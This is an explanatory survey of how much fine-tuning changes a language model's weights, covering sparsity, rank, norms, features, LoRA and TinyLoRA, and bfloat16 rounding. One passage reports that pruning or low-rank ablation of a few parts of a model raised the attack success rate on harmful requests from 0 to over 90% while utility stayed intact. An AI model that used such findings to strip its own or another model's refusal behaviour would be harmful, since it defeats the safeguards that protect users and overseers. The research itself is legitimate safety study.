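# How little fine-tuning changes a language model, and which parameters carry its safety behaviour

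## Weights, activations and four ways a change can be small

Fine-tuning trains a language model further after it has learned from a large body of text. It can turn a model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions and refuses dangerous requests. But by several measures it changes very little inside the model, which keeps most of its general abilities.

How much fine-tuning changes a language model depends on the measure. Researchers have measured how many weights change, how many directions change, the total size of the change, and how many internal features change. These measures can give different results for the same model.

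### The parts of a layer

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Nearly all current models are transformers, which stack dozens of similar layers. Each token enters as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and each layer adds something to that vector and passes it on. Researchers commonly call this running sum the residual stream (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The vector a layer produces for a given input is an activation, the model's internal representation of that input.

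Each layer has two blocks. The attention block carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. Its query and key matrices (Q and K) turn activations into scores that set how much each earlier token counts, and its value and output matrices (V and O) determine what information is carried over from those tokens. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) block works on each token separately. It multiplies the activation by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return it to the original length. Many recent models use two matrices, "gate" and "up", for the first step and a "down" matrix for the last, which gives them seven matrices per layer. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, measured all seven in every layer, for a total of 168 matrices in a model with half a billion parameters and 252 in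 one with eight billion.

Each entry in these matrices is a learned number called a weight, or parameter. A neuron is a whole row or column acting as a unit. In the MLP, for example, a column of the first matrix responds to some pattern in the activation, and the matching row of the last matrix supplies what the layer adds when that pattern is present. Activations are computed afresh for each input, while the weights stay the same. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but it affects behaviour only through the activations. Much of the confusion about "small" changes comes from not distinguishing changes in weights from changes in activations.

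### The training stages, and refusal

Pre-training comes first and usually takes most of the computation. The model learns to predict the next token across a very large amount of text, and gains broad knowledge but no settled habit of answering questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example answers that people or other models wrote or chose in advance. Preference training uses pairs of answers, one marked as better, and makes the better one more likely. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Reinforcement learning (RL) gives each answer a reward, such as a point for a correct solution to a maths problem, and makes high-reward answers more likely. In on-policy RL, the model learns from answers it has just produced.

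*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes the conventional pipeline as pre-training, then SFT, then RL. Some models skip a stage. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, went straight from pre-training to RL. The paper counts DPO as a form of RL, but others keep the two apart because DPO usually learns from answers collected beforehand. A claim about what "RL" does to a model's weights may or may not cover DPO.

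Refusal is only one of the things developers want from safety training, but researchers measure it most often because it is easy to test. They give the model a set of harmful requests and record the attack success rate, the share that the model does not refuse. They also record utility, the model's general ability, as accuracy on ordinary benchmarks. Both measures are needed, because a model damaged so badly that it outputs gibberish will also fail to refuse, and only the drop in utility reveals the damage. The interesting cases are those where only one of the two measures changes. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), ablation (removing or zeroing parts of a model) raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90% and left utility largely intact. However, the attack success rate also counts answers that do not refuse but are of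 no help to anybody.

### Four meanings of small

The update is the fine-tuned weights minus the starting weights. For a single matrix $W$ the usual symbol is $\Delta W$.

An update can be small by being sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. Update sparsity is the share of weights whose stored value is the same before and after fine-tuning. A sparse update does not make a model sparse, because weights that were nearly all non-zero before fine-tuning remain so afterwards.

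An update can also be small in the sense that it acts along few directions. The number of independent directions in a matrix is its rank, and low-rank adapters, a popular and cheap way to fine-tune, fix this number at a low value from the outset. The standard tool for finding the directions is singular value decomposition, which rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots + \sigma_r u_r v_r^\top$$

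Each piece has an input direction $v$, an output direction $u$ and a strength $\sigma$, its singular value. The piece multiplies the amount of an activation that lies along $v$ by $\sigma$ and outputs the result along $u$. The input directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The decomposition lists the pieces from strongest to weakest, and the number with non-zero strength is the rank, $r$. The directions in the strongest pieces are the matrix's principal directions.

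It is tempting to assume that an update touching few weights must have low rank, or the other way round. Two 4-by-4 updates show that neither follows:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&0&0\\0&2&0&0\\0&0&2&0\\0&0&0&2\end{pmatrix}\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

$A$ changes only 4 of the 16 weights, but its rows are linearly independent, so its rank is 4, the maximum for a matrix of this shape. $B$ changes all 16 weights, but it is the outer product of a column vector and a row vector, whose entries here are all ones. Each entry of $B$ is one number from the column vector times one number from the row vector. The output lies along the same direction for every input, so the rank is 1. Any two vectors without a zero entry would also give a rank-1 matrix that changes every weight.

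| | $A$ (diagonal) | $B$ (outer product) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights changed | 4 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Rank | 4 | 1 |
| Total size (Frobenius norm) | 4 | 4 |
| Largest singular value (spectral norm) | 2 | 4 |

The third row of the table shows the third meaning of small, which is total size. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries, and papers usually give the norm of the update as a share of the norm of the starting weights. $A$ and $B$ are equal on this measure. In seven publicly released pairs of a base model and its instruction-following version, Altaf found updates between 1% and 13% of the size of the weights. In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model whose developers published each stage, SFT changed the weights by 9.8% of their size, while DPO and RL each changed them by less than 0.5%. The updates that produced specialised coding and mathematics models were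 much larger, at about the size of the weights themselves.

The fourth meaning concerns features rather than weights. A single activation mixes many concepts, and interpretability researchers try to separate it into features, which are directions that each stand for something recognisable, such as a request for harmful instructions. To compare two models, they can train a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that learns one dictionary of features for both models, with a separate direction for each feature in each model. If a feature's direction has almost no length in the base model but substantial length in the fine-tuned one, fine-tuning appears to have created the feature. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used crosscoders to compare the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found features particular to the chat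 model, including several that respond to different grounds for refusal.

This count depends more than the other three on the method used to measure it. The original training objective for crosscoders could shrink a feature's base-model direction to zero even when the base model had the concept, and most of the 3,176 features that one such crosscoder labelled "chat-only" turned out not to be specific to the chat model. A revised objective removed most of these artefacts, but it still cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has begun to respond to different inputs. Within those limits, crosscoders can locate a behaviour within a model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models that had undergone narrow fine-tuning, for example on false facts, and isolated directions that cause the new behaviour.

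### Why papers seem to disagree

When two papers both report that fine-tuning changes "a small part" of a model, they may have measured different things. For example, Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL updates leave most weights unchanged but have nearly full rank. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, kept only the strongest direction of each matrix's RL update, scaled it up to the size of the whole update, and recovered over 99% of the gain in reasoning performance. These results are compatible, because the first concerns the rank of the update and the second concerns how much of the performance gain one direction per matrix can recover.

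An update can be nearly full rank and still be concentrated in a few directions, because rank counts weak and strong directions equally. In an SFT update that Altaf measured, 97% of the singular values were above 1% of the largest. For random noise the figure is 99.6%, so this count barely distinguishes the update from noise. Stable rank, which divides the update's total squared size by the squared size of its strongest direction, is 4.5 times lower for the update than for noise. The update has a few strong directions and many weak ones. In very small updates, some of the weak directions may come from the rounding of stored weights rather than from training. In the RL stage of OLMo 2, only 3% of the directions were stronger than anything rounding could produce by itself.

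Cai and colleagues did not find the same dominance of one direction after SFT, so their result should not be generalized to all fine-tuning. The number of weights that change also depends partly on the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) compares two optimizers in RL on an eight-billion-parameter model. AdamW, the usual choice, changed about 10% of the weights, while plain stochastic gradient descent changed 0.01% and produced an update with a lower effective rank.

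Some claims of smallness fit none of the four meanings neatly. In *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces*, Zhang, Liu and Shao (2023) adapted two older models, BERT and RoBERTa, by adjusting 32 numbers per layer on most tasks. Changing any one of these numbers moves all the weights in its layer together along a fixed direction. The update is small in how many numbers are adjusted in training, but it is not sparse and not necessarily low in rank.

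### Small in the weights, large in the activations

When an activation $h$ enters a weight matrix $W$, the output is $Wh$ before fine-tuning and $Wh + \Delta W h$ afterwards. The effect of the update, $\Delta W h$, depends on how $h$ lies relative to the update's input directions. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the example matrix $A$ returns (2, 2, 2, 2) and $B$ returns (4, 4, 4, 4), twice as much from an update of the same total size. For (1, −1, 1, −1), $A$ again doubles the input but $B$ returns zero. The most that an update can stretch any input is its largest singular value, the spectral norm, which is higher when an update of fixed total size is concentrated in fewer directions. In a matrix 4,096 wide, the spectral norm is 64 times larger when the update has one direction than when it spreads evenly over all of them.

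Training tends to produce concentrated changes that act strongly on the activations that occur. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, show why in the simplest case. When a network takes one step of gradient descent on one example, the update to a weight matrix is an outer product whose input direction is the activation that example fed into the matrix. The update therefore acts at full strength if the same example is presented again. With many examples in a batch, the update is a sum of such products, but in their experiments on small networks its stable rank stayed below 10 out of a possible 300. In their idealised wide network, an update can match the weights in spectral norm while its typical entry is smaller than a typical weight by a factor of the square root of the width. Whether the weights have moved "only a negligible amount" therefore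 depends on the norm used to measure the change.

Real fine-tuning is less extreme, partly because pre-trained weights are far from random. A rough calculation from Altaf's average stable ranks for the weights and SFT updates of two small models implies that an update with 10% of the weights' total size would have about 14% of their spectral norm in one model and 24% in the other. Changes also build up with depth, since each layer receives activations that earlier layers have already altered.

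The effect of an update depends on its directions as well as its size and concentration. Altaf tested this on Qwen3-0.6B, whose base version solves 59.5% of a set of school maths problems. The real post-training update produces the instruction-following model, which scores 64.5%. Adding random updates of the same size to the base model instead lowered accuracy to between 4% and 6%. Accuracy fell just as far when the random update had exactly the same singular values as the real one and differed only in its directions.

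A count of altered weights can mislead in the same way, because some weights affect a model's output far more than others. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng, 2026) estimated how much a slight change to each weight in a 1.7-billion-parameter model would shift its output probabilities. The most sensitive 1% of weights included 47% of those that RL pushed hardest at the start of training, compared with 1% expected by chance. In some models, the whole model seems to depend on a few single parameters, called "super weights". In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed a handful of them in OLMo-7B, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from under 10 to about 42,000. Four other models collapsed similarly. In five more, where the researchers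 chose the weights by magnitude alone, zeroing them had no measurable effect.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also have conspicuous effects on activations, even though it does not zero super weights. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with those of the models they came from, using random web text unrelated to the training. The average difference on the first few tokens indicated the subject of the training data, and adding this difference to the activations during generation produced text resembling that data. The researchers suspect that the models overfit to data about a single subject. Mixing ordinary pre-training text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, so broader kinds of fine-tuning may leave a much fainter one.

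## How few adjustable numbers fine-tuning needs

The measures described so far apply to an update after training. Researchers can also restrict training to a few adjustable numbers from the start and see how much of the usual improvement remains. In some cases, a model with billions of weights gets better at mathematics when training adjusts only 13 numbers, or even one.

### Intrinsic dimension

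Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* with a toy problem. It has 1,000 adjustable numbers in ten groups of 100, and the first group must sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on up to 10. Because there are only ten conditions, one can move from any solution in 990 independent directions and still have a solution. The problem's intrinsic dimension is the number of remaining directions, which is 10.

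Nobody can count the conditions that a real neural network has to meet, so Li and colleagues estimate the number by experiment. They write all $D$ weights of the network as one long vector $\theta$ and set

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pv$$

Here $\theta_0$ holds the starting weights, $v$ is a short vector of $d$ numbers, and $P$ is a $D$-by-$d$ matrix of random numbers that turns $v$ into a change to all the weights. Training adjusts only $v$, which starts at zero so that training begins from the original network. The researchers repeat the experiment with longer and longer vectors until the network reaches 90% of the performance of ordinary training. That length is the measured intrinsic dimension. They chose 90% rather than 100% because fully matching a very well-tuned network can take nearly as many numbers as the network has weights, and because small random differences between runs would change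 the estimate a lot at a 100% threshold.

A small network for recognising handwritten digits had 199,210 weights but an intrinsic dimension of about 750. Across 20 such networks, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. The task affected the intrinsic dimension far more. When Li and colleagues assigned 50,000 digit labels at random, so that a network could only memorise them, the network needed about 190,000 adjustable numbers. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a network with 1.2 million weights needed more than 500,000.

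These networks all started from random weights, whereas a pre-trained language model has already done most of its learning. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the method to pre-trained models, with a variant that uses a few of the numbers to scale the change in each layer. RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of weights, needed 207 numbers to reach the 90% mark on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, and 774 on a similar test with pairs of questions. The smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 and 8,030. Aghajanyan and colleagues also pre-trained a RoBERTa model from scratch and, measuring it at intervals, found that the intrinsic dimension of six tasks fell steadily, although pre-training used none of the tasks' data. Among existing models, larger ones tended to need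 fewer numbers. This suggests that fine-tuning has less to specify when a model has already learned more.

The 90% threshold makes these figures look a little better than they are, because it is a share of the final accuracy, not of the improvement. In *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces*, Zhang and colleagues got 89.3% on MRPC by fully fine-tuning RoBERTa-Base, and 68.4% with all the transformer layers frozen. Ninety per cent of 89.3% is 80.4%, which a model reaches with only 57% of the gain from training those layers.

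Random directions are also inefficient. Zhang and colleagues replaced the random matrix $P$ with directions taken from real training. They first fine-tuned a model normally, saving its weights at 32 points on most tasks, and used singular value decomposition to find the directions that these snapshots span in each layer. They then retrained the model from the same starting point, moving only along those directions. Over eight language tasks, BERT averaged 81.2 with 32 numbers per layer, against 82.1 with full fine-tuning and 72.5 with 32 random directions. It scored 69.8 with its layers frozen, so the random directions added little. In all of these runs, the final classifier and the table that turns tokens into vectors trained without restriction. The 32 numbers were an average of 16 separately initialised sets.

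This is weaker evidence for "tiny subspaces" than it looks. Any 32 snapshots span at most 32 directions, however complicated the path between them, and the last snapshot is a good solution. The second run therefore searches a space that contains, or nearly contains, the first run's solution. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues built a space of eight directions from one snapshot for each of the eight tasks, and BERT averaged 82.5 in it. When they left out the snapshot for the task being tested, the average fell to 76.5. That is still better than random directions, so related tasks share something, but most of the benefit came from having solved the same task before.

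### Low-rank adapters

The most popular way to fine-tune with fewer numbers is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which dates from 2021. It freezes each weight matrix $W$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. $BA$ passes every input through $r$ numbers, so its rank cannot exceed $r$. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. The adapter has $r(d+k)$ trainable parameters. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and rank 8, this is 65,536, or 0.39% of the 16.8 million weights in the matrix. A smaller adapter needs less memory in training, and a company can keep many adapters ready for a single shared model.

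LoRA's minimum rank is 1, and even then the number of values it trains depends on the width of the matrices. Applied to every attention and MLP matrix in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, LoRA trains about 2.5 million numbers at rank 1 and 81 million at rank 32. A variant called LoRA-XS trains fewer by building its update from the weight matrix $W$ itself. It takes the components of $W$'s singular value decomposition with the $r$ largest singular values, freezes them, and trains only an $r$-by-$r$ matrix that recombines them. At rank 1 this leaves one number per matrix, or 196 for the whole model.

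### Thirteen parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, removed the remaining limit with a method they call TinyLoRA. Its update to each matrix is

$$\Delta W = U\Sigma\,(v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \dots + v_uP_u)\,V^\top$$

$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ are frozen factors of $W$, as in LoRA-XS. The main experiments keep only the two strongest input directions of $W$ and the two strongest output directions. Each $P_i$ is a small frozen matrix of random numbers, and training adjusts only the $u$ numbers $v_i$. The sum in brackets sets how strongly the update connects each input direction to each output direction, so there are four connections per matrix.

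Matrices can also share their trainable numbers. If 196 matrices are split into groups of 16 and each group shares one number, the model has 13 trainable numbers, with the last group containing only four matrices. If all the matrices share one number, the model has a single trainable parameter.

Morris and colleagues tested the method on the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B, using RL with a reward for each correct final answer. The training problems came from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The model solved 91% of the test problems with 13 trainable numbers, which take up 26 bytes, and 95% with 120. SFT did much worse, reaching 83% and 84% at the same sizes, and worked best with at least a million trainable numbers.

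The gain from training the 13 numbers is less clear, because the paper gives two different scores for the model before training. The gain is 15 points if the model started at the 76% given in the text, and three or four points if it started at the 88.2% given in the table of results.

That table also covers training on harder problems. The average score on six maths benchmarks was 40.3 before training, 50.1 with 13 trainable numbers, 53.2 with 196, and 55.2 with all 7.6 billion. On these figures, 13 numbers recovered about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and 196 recovered 87%. However, nearly two-thirds of the 13-number gain came from two competition tests with only 70 problems between them. The scores before training and after full fine-tuning came from an earlier paper, and the scores before training look like those of a different model. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026),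 in *How Low Can You Go*, measured 88.0% on GSM8K and 64.0% on the harder MATH-500 for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. The table lists nearly the same scores, 88.2% and 64.6%, for the instruction-following version before training. If the table compares a trained instruction-following model with an untrained base model, it overstates what the 13 numbers achieved.

The comparison between RL and SFT does not depend on the starting score. Morris and colleagues explain the difference by how much information each method gives the model. In SFT, the model sees a worked solution and has to make every token more likely, including incidental wording, because nothing marks which parts lead to the right answer. In RL, it writes several solutions of its own and learns only which were correct, which is at most one bit for each. Over many attempts, training strengthens the features that go with correct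 answers, and the effects of the rest cancel out. A very small adapter would then have room for what RL teaches but not for what SFT teaches. The experiment does not isolate this hypothesis, because the two methods also differ in whether the model wrote the solutions itself. Morris and colleagues note that SFT might behave differently if the model trained on its own outputs.

### Other models and other tasks

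In experiments by Morris and colleagues, larger models needed fewer trainable numbers to come close to the performance of full fine-tuning. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and hardly improved with fewer than five. One possible reason is that Qwen's pre-training data included similar maths problems. Morris and colleagues also suggest that the models already had the necessary knowledge and that fine-tuning only had to change their style, for example by making their solutions longer.

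Kulkarni and colleagues ran a broader comparison of ten models, using adapters with between one and 81 million trainable numbers. They used a simpler form of TinyLoRA in which all the matrices share the same numbers. Training the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with RL raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 6.9 points with 4 numbers, 16.9 with 256, and 28.5 with a rank-32 LoRA. On Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B, training 4 or fewer numbers changed accuracy by at most 1.9 points on either GSM8K or MATH-500. The rank-32 LoRA raised the GSM8K scores of Llama and Mistral by about 19 points, so these two models had room to improve, but TinyLoRA's random directions apparently contained nothing useful for them.

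Even the gains on Qwen need careful reading. A model can produce an answer by drawing each token at random according to its probabilities, or by always taking the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. The gains of 6.9, 16.9 and 28.5 points are for random draws. Kulkarni and colleagues also measured greedy accuracy, and in a set of runs on a different selection of maths problems the contrast is plain:

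| Qwen2.5-7B (base version) | MATH-500, random draws | MATH-500, greedy | GSM8K, random draws | GSM8K, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 43.5% | 64.0% | 64.9% | 88.0% |
| Gain with 1 number | +4.0 | +0.4 | +3.9 | 0.0 |
| Gain with 4 numbers | +7.5 | −0.1 | +8.4 | −1.1 |
| Gain with 16 numbers | +14.8 | +4.6 | +14.8 | +0.7 |

With 4 trainable numbers, RL raised the accuracy of randomly sampled answers by 7 or 8 points and left greedy accuracy about the same. This would be expected if training mainly made the model's sampling less random, so that it more often gave answers that were already likely. A single number might well be enough for that. With 16 numbers, there is some improvement on MATH-500 that less random sampling does not explain.

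The choice of training algorithm also matters. With so few numbers to set, Kulkarni and colleagues could use Bayesian optimisation instead of gradients. This method tries a setting, counts how many problems the model solves, and uses a statistical model of past trials to choose the next setting. With 4 numbers on Qwen2.5-7B, it raised MATH-500 accuracy on random draws by 10.3 points, compared with 6.9 for RL in the same search space. A poor score for a tiny adapter may therefore mean that training missed a good setting. On the three non-Qwen base models, the two methods performed about equally well, which makes it more likely that no setting in those search spaces would have raised accuracy much.

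Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, took TinyLoRA beyond mathematics and used its small size to prove something about the trained models. A generalisation bound is a guarantee that accuracy on new problems will not fall below a certain level. Theirs takes the model's accuracy on the training problems and subtracts a penalty, which for a 95% guarantee is

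$$\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+2\ln C+\ln 40}{2m}}$$

where $C$ is the number of bits needed to write down the update, $m$ is the number of training problems, and $n$ is the number of answers sampled for each. (A further small term applies when the researchers estimate accuracy from a sample of the training problems.) Their maths dataset had about 456,000 problems. An update of 1,000 bits would then cost about 3 percentage points. An update of 2.5 million numbers at 2.3 bits each would give a penalty above 200 points, so the bound would guarantee nothing.

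Zhu and colleagues obtained accuracy guarantees for a Qwen model with four billion parameters, trained on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the base model's accuracy and 6–11% below the trained model's measured accuracy. The guarantees apply only to new problems from the same source as the training problems.

The researchers first trained a rank-64 LoRA as a teacher. They then trained the tiny adapter on the teacher's scores for every token in answers that the student model had written, and finally rounded each of the adapter's numbers to one of five values. The resulting models kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy. On maths, learning from the teacher gave 10% higher training rewards than training the tiny adapter directly with RL for the same number of steps. So a small search space can contain a good solution that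 is hard to find by training directly in that space, and searching a larger space first can help to find it.

The result also complicates the information argument about SFT. A teacher that gives feedback on every token supplies much more information than one bit per answer, yet the tiny adapter did better with it, so a dense signal is evidently not an obstacle in itself. SFT may do poorly at this scale partly because it trains the model on text that the model would not have written.

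### What a small search space implies

These experiments show that a small search space can be enough, but not that ordinary fine-tuning stays in one. In the toy problem of the ten sums, a random ten-dimensional space will almost certainly contain a solution because solutions are so plentiful. Ordinary gradient descent on the same problem would change all 1,000 numbers and arrive at a different solution. A low intrinsic dimension means that many solutions exist near the starting point, but it does not determine which one unrestricted training will reach. The results in this section are therefore compatible with the nearly full-rank RL updates that Mukherjee and colleagues measured.

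Training only a few parameters can still change many weights. In TinyLoRA, a single shared number can change practically every weight in all 196 adapted matrices of Qwen2.5-7B. The update to each matrix is dense and has a rank of at most 2, and the formula does not limit its size. Most of the update's content comes from $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$, which carry what the model learned in pre-training. The 13-parameter result therefore does not show that 13 of the model's weights hold its skill at mathematics. Finding out which weights change in unrestricted training requires separate measurements.

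### Low-rank and full fine-tuning compared

LoRA can match full fine-tuning in some kinds of training but not others. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that a properly configured LoRA can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computation. Even rank 1 can be enough for RL. A set of notes on the same study, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*, gives the conditions. LoRA does well on small and medium-sized datasets, and when it covers the MLP matrices as well as attention. It does worse than full fine-tuning when the data exceed what the adapter can hold. Large batches, meaning many examples per training step, also reduce its performance more than that of full fine-tuning. Raising the rank does not fix this, because the problem comes from training a product of two matrices.

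Morris and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. Full fine-tuning raised its average score from 37.2 to 59.5. An adapter with 196 trainable numbers recovered only 29% of that gain, and one with about 100,000 recovered 80%.

Even if LoRA and full fine-tuning score equally, they may have found different solutions. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compares the weight matrices themselves. It decomposes each matrix into its singular directions before and after fine-tuning, then checks whether each of the ten strongest directions in the fine-tuned matrix has a close match in the original. All ten had a match after full fine-tuning, but some had none after LoRA. The paper calls these new directions "intruder dimensions" and also found them with four other variants of LoRA. They grew stronger and changed direction as LoRA training went on. They were absent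 from one LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics at a very high rank of 2,048, and that model closely resembled a fully fine-tuned one.

TinyLoRA and LoRA-XS cannot produce intruders of this kind, because they only recombine directions that are already among the strongest in the matrix. The form of an adapter therefore partly determines what its update looks like. If a study fine-tunes with LoRA and finds a few dominant directions, they may be a result of using LoRA, so full fine-tuning has to be tested separately.

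## How many weights change in ordinary fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight. SFT changes nearly all the weights in the stored model, while RL leaves a much larger share unchanged. Later counts have mostly confirmed this difference but disagree about its size, and part of the difference comes from the way computers round numbers.

### The first counts

For a model with $n$ weights, whose stored values are $\theta^0$ before fine-tuning and $\theta^1$ afterwards, update sparsity is

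$$1-\frac{\text{number of positions where }\theta^0\text{ and }\theta^1\text{ differ}}{n}$$

Mukherjee and colleagues calculated the share of weights that fine-tuning left unchanged in publicly released models, counting differences of up to 0.00001 as no change. RL, including DPO and similar methods, left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged. The figure for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went through more than 8,000 steps of RL, was 86%. The three SFT stages they examined left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged.

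RL changed a similar share of the weights in nearly every matrix, across all layers. The exception was the layer-normalisation weights, which rescale activations between blocks and hardly changed. The updates also had between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum rank. This is expected, because an update that changes a fifth of a large matrix's entries at scattered positions will almost always have full or nearly full rank.

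Longer training changes more weights, but the count seems to level off. Mukherjee and colleagues found that during one run of PRIME, an on-policy RL method that also rewards intermediate steps, the share of unchanged weights fell gradually and settled at around 80%.

### Retraining only the changed weights

If RL changes only a fifth of the weights, perhaps the rest don't need to be trained. To test this, Mukherjee and colleagues first trained a model normally and marked every weight that changed. They then repeated the training from the same starting model, with the same data and settings, but froze all the unmarked weights.

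The second model did at least as well as the fully trained model. With DPO it averaged 41.9 on five reasoning tests, against 40.3, and with PRIME it scored 72.2 on MATH-500, against 69.8. In the DPO experiment 94.0% of its weights matched those of the fully trained model, and in the PRIME experiment 90.5% did.

The matching figures look stronger than they are because the unmarked weights were bound to match. The first pass did not change them, and the second pass could not. If the fully trained models were about as sparse as the released DPO and PRIME models, roughly two-thirds of the marked weights matched in the first experiment and three-fifths in the second. The method also requires running the full training first to find out which weights to mark.

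RL can also work by training other subsets of weights. Before training began, Zhang and colleagues chose weights by how sensitive the model's output is to each one. Training only the most sensitive 0.1% of Qwen3-1.7B's weights recovered 85% of the gain from full RL on MATH-500, and training 5% recovered 99%. Random subsets of the same size did much worse. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026), however, reports that many independent random subsets each suffice for RL on reasoning tasks. The two papers differ on how well random subsets work, perhaps because sparse training needs different settings, but neither suggests that RL has to use one particular set of weights.

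The weights that RL changes overlap between runs more than chance would predict. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a DPO run with a different random seed, each run changed 36.7% of the weights. About 60% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with the 37% expected by chance. Two runs that differed in seed, data and algorithm still had more than twice as many changed weights in common as expected by chance.

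### How rounding hides small changes

Most RL systems run the model with weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with seven bits for the digits after the leading one. The gap between neighbouring values in this format grows with the size of the number. Between 0.5 and 1 the stored values are 0.0039 apart, while near 0.01 they are only 0.00006 apart. Adding the same 0.00005 to two weights therefore has different results:

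| Stored weight | Gap to the next stored value | After adding 0.00005 | Nearest stored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.0039 | 0.75005 | 0.75 (no change) |
| 0.01001 | 0.00006 | 0.01006 | 0.01007 (changed) |

An update has to exceed half the gap, or about 0.00195, to change the stored value of the larger weight. That threshold is 39 times the update in the example.

Small updates can still add up because training systems commonly keep a 32-bit copy of the weights, called master weights, and round it to bfloat16 each time they run the model. After 40 updates of 0.00005, the master copy of the larger weight would have moved far enough to change the rounded value. If the system updates the bfloat16 weights directly, rounding erases each small update and the weight never changes. Such training needs a higher learning rate (the setting that scales each update) to compensate, according to *Precision-Aware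 Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026).

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured how many weight changes are lost to rounding at each step of RL. About 99% of weights received a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same from one step to the next. At the learning rate they used, the optimizer typically moves a weight by about 0.000003 per step, but a weight has to move by roughly 1/256 of its own size for its bfloat16 value to change. Any weight larger than about 0.0008 will therefore usually stay the same, and most weights in a language model are larger than that.

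Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, compared number formats during RL on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. They counted the weights that changed between one transfer of weights to the text-generating machines and the next:

| Number format | Weights changed |
|---|---|
| 32-bit master copy | 99.5% |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | 2.4% |
| bfloat16 | 0.6% |
| 8-bit floating point (FP8) | 0.07% |

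The training is the same in every row, so the differences come only from the number format. FP16 shows more changes than bfloat16 because it uses ten bits for the digits instead of seven.

### A stricter count

These figures are for single steps or short stretches of training. Over a whole run the small movements accumulate, and many more weights end up with new values. Ignoring every difference below 0.00001 can miss some of these changes. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this threshold treats 0.000001 and 0.000002 as equal, although one is twice the other. A weight of 0.0015 can also move to the next bfloat16 value and still count as unchanged. The paper instead counts a weight as unchanged only if its bfloat16 value stays the same.

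By this rule, RL left between 36% and 92% of the weights unchanged, and SFT left between 0.6% and 18.8%. The lowest RL figures came from two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model after unusually long training on a mixture of subjects. Some models appear in both kinds of count, which shows how much the rule matters:

| Model after RL or preference training | Unchanged, ignoring differences up to 0.00001 | Unchanged, strict count |
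|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B (KTO) | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Tülu 3 70B (DPO) | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | 77.4% | 53.8% |
| DeepCoder 1.5B | 70.3% | 45.5% |
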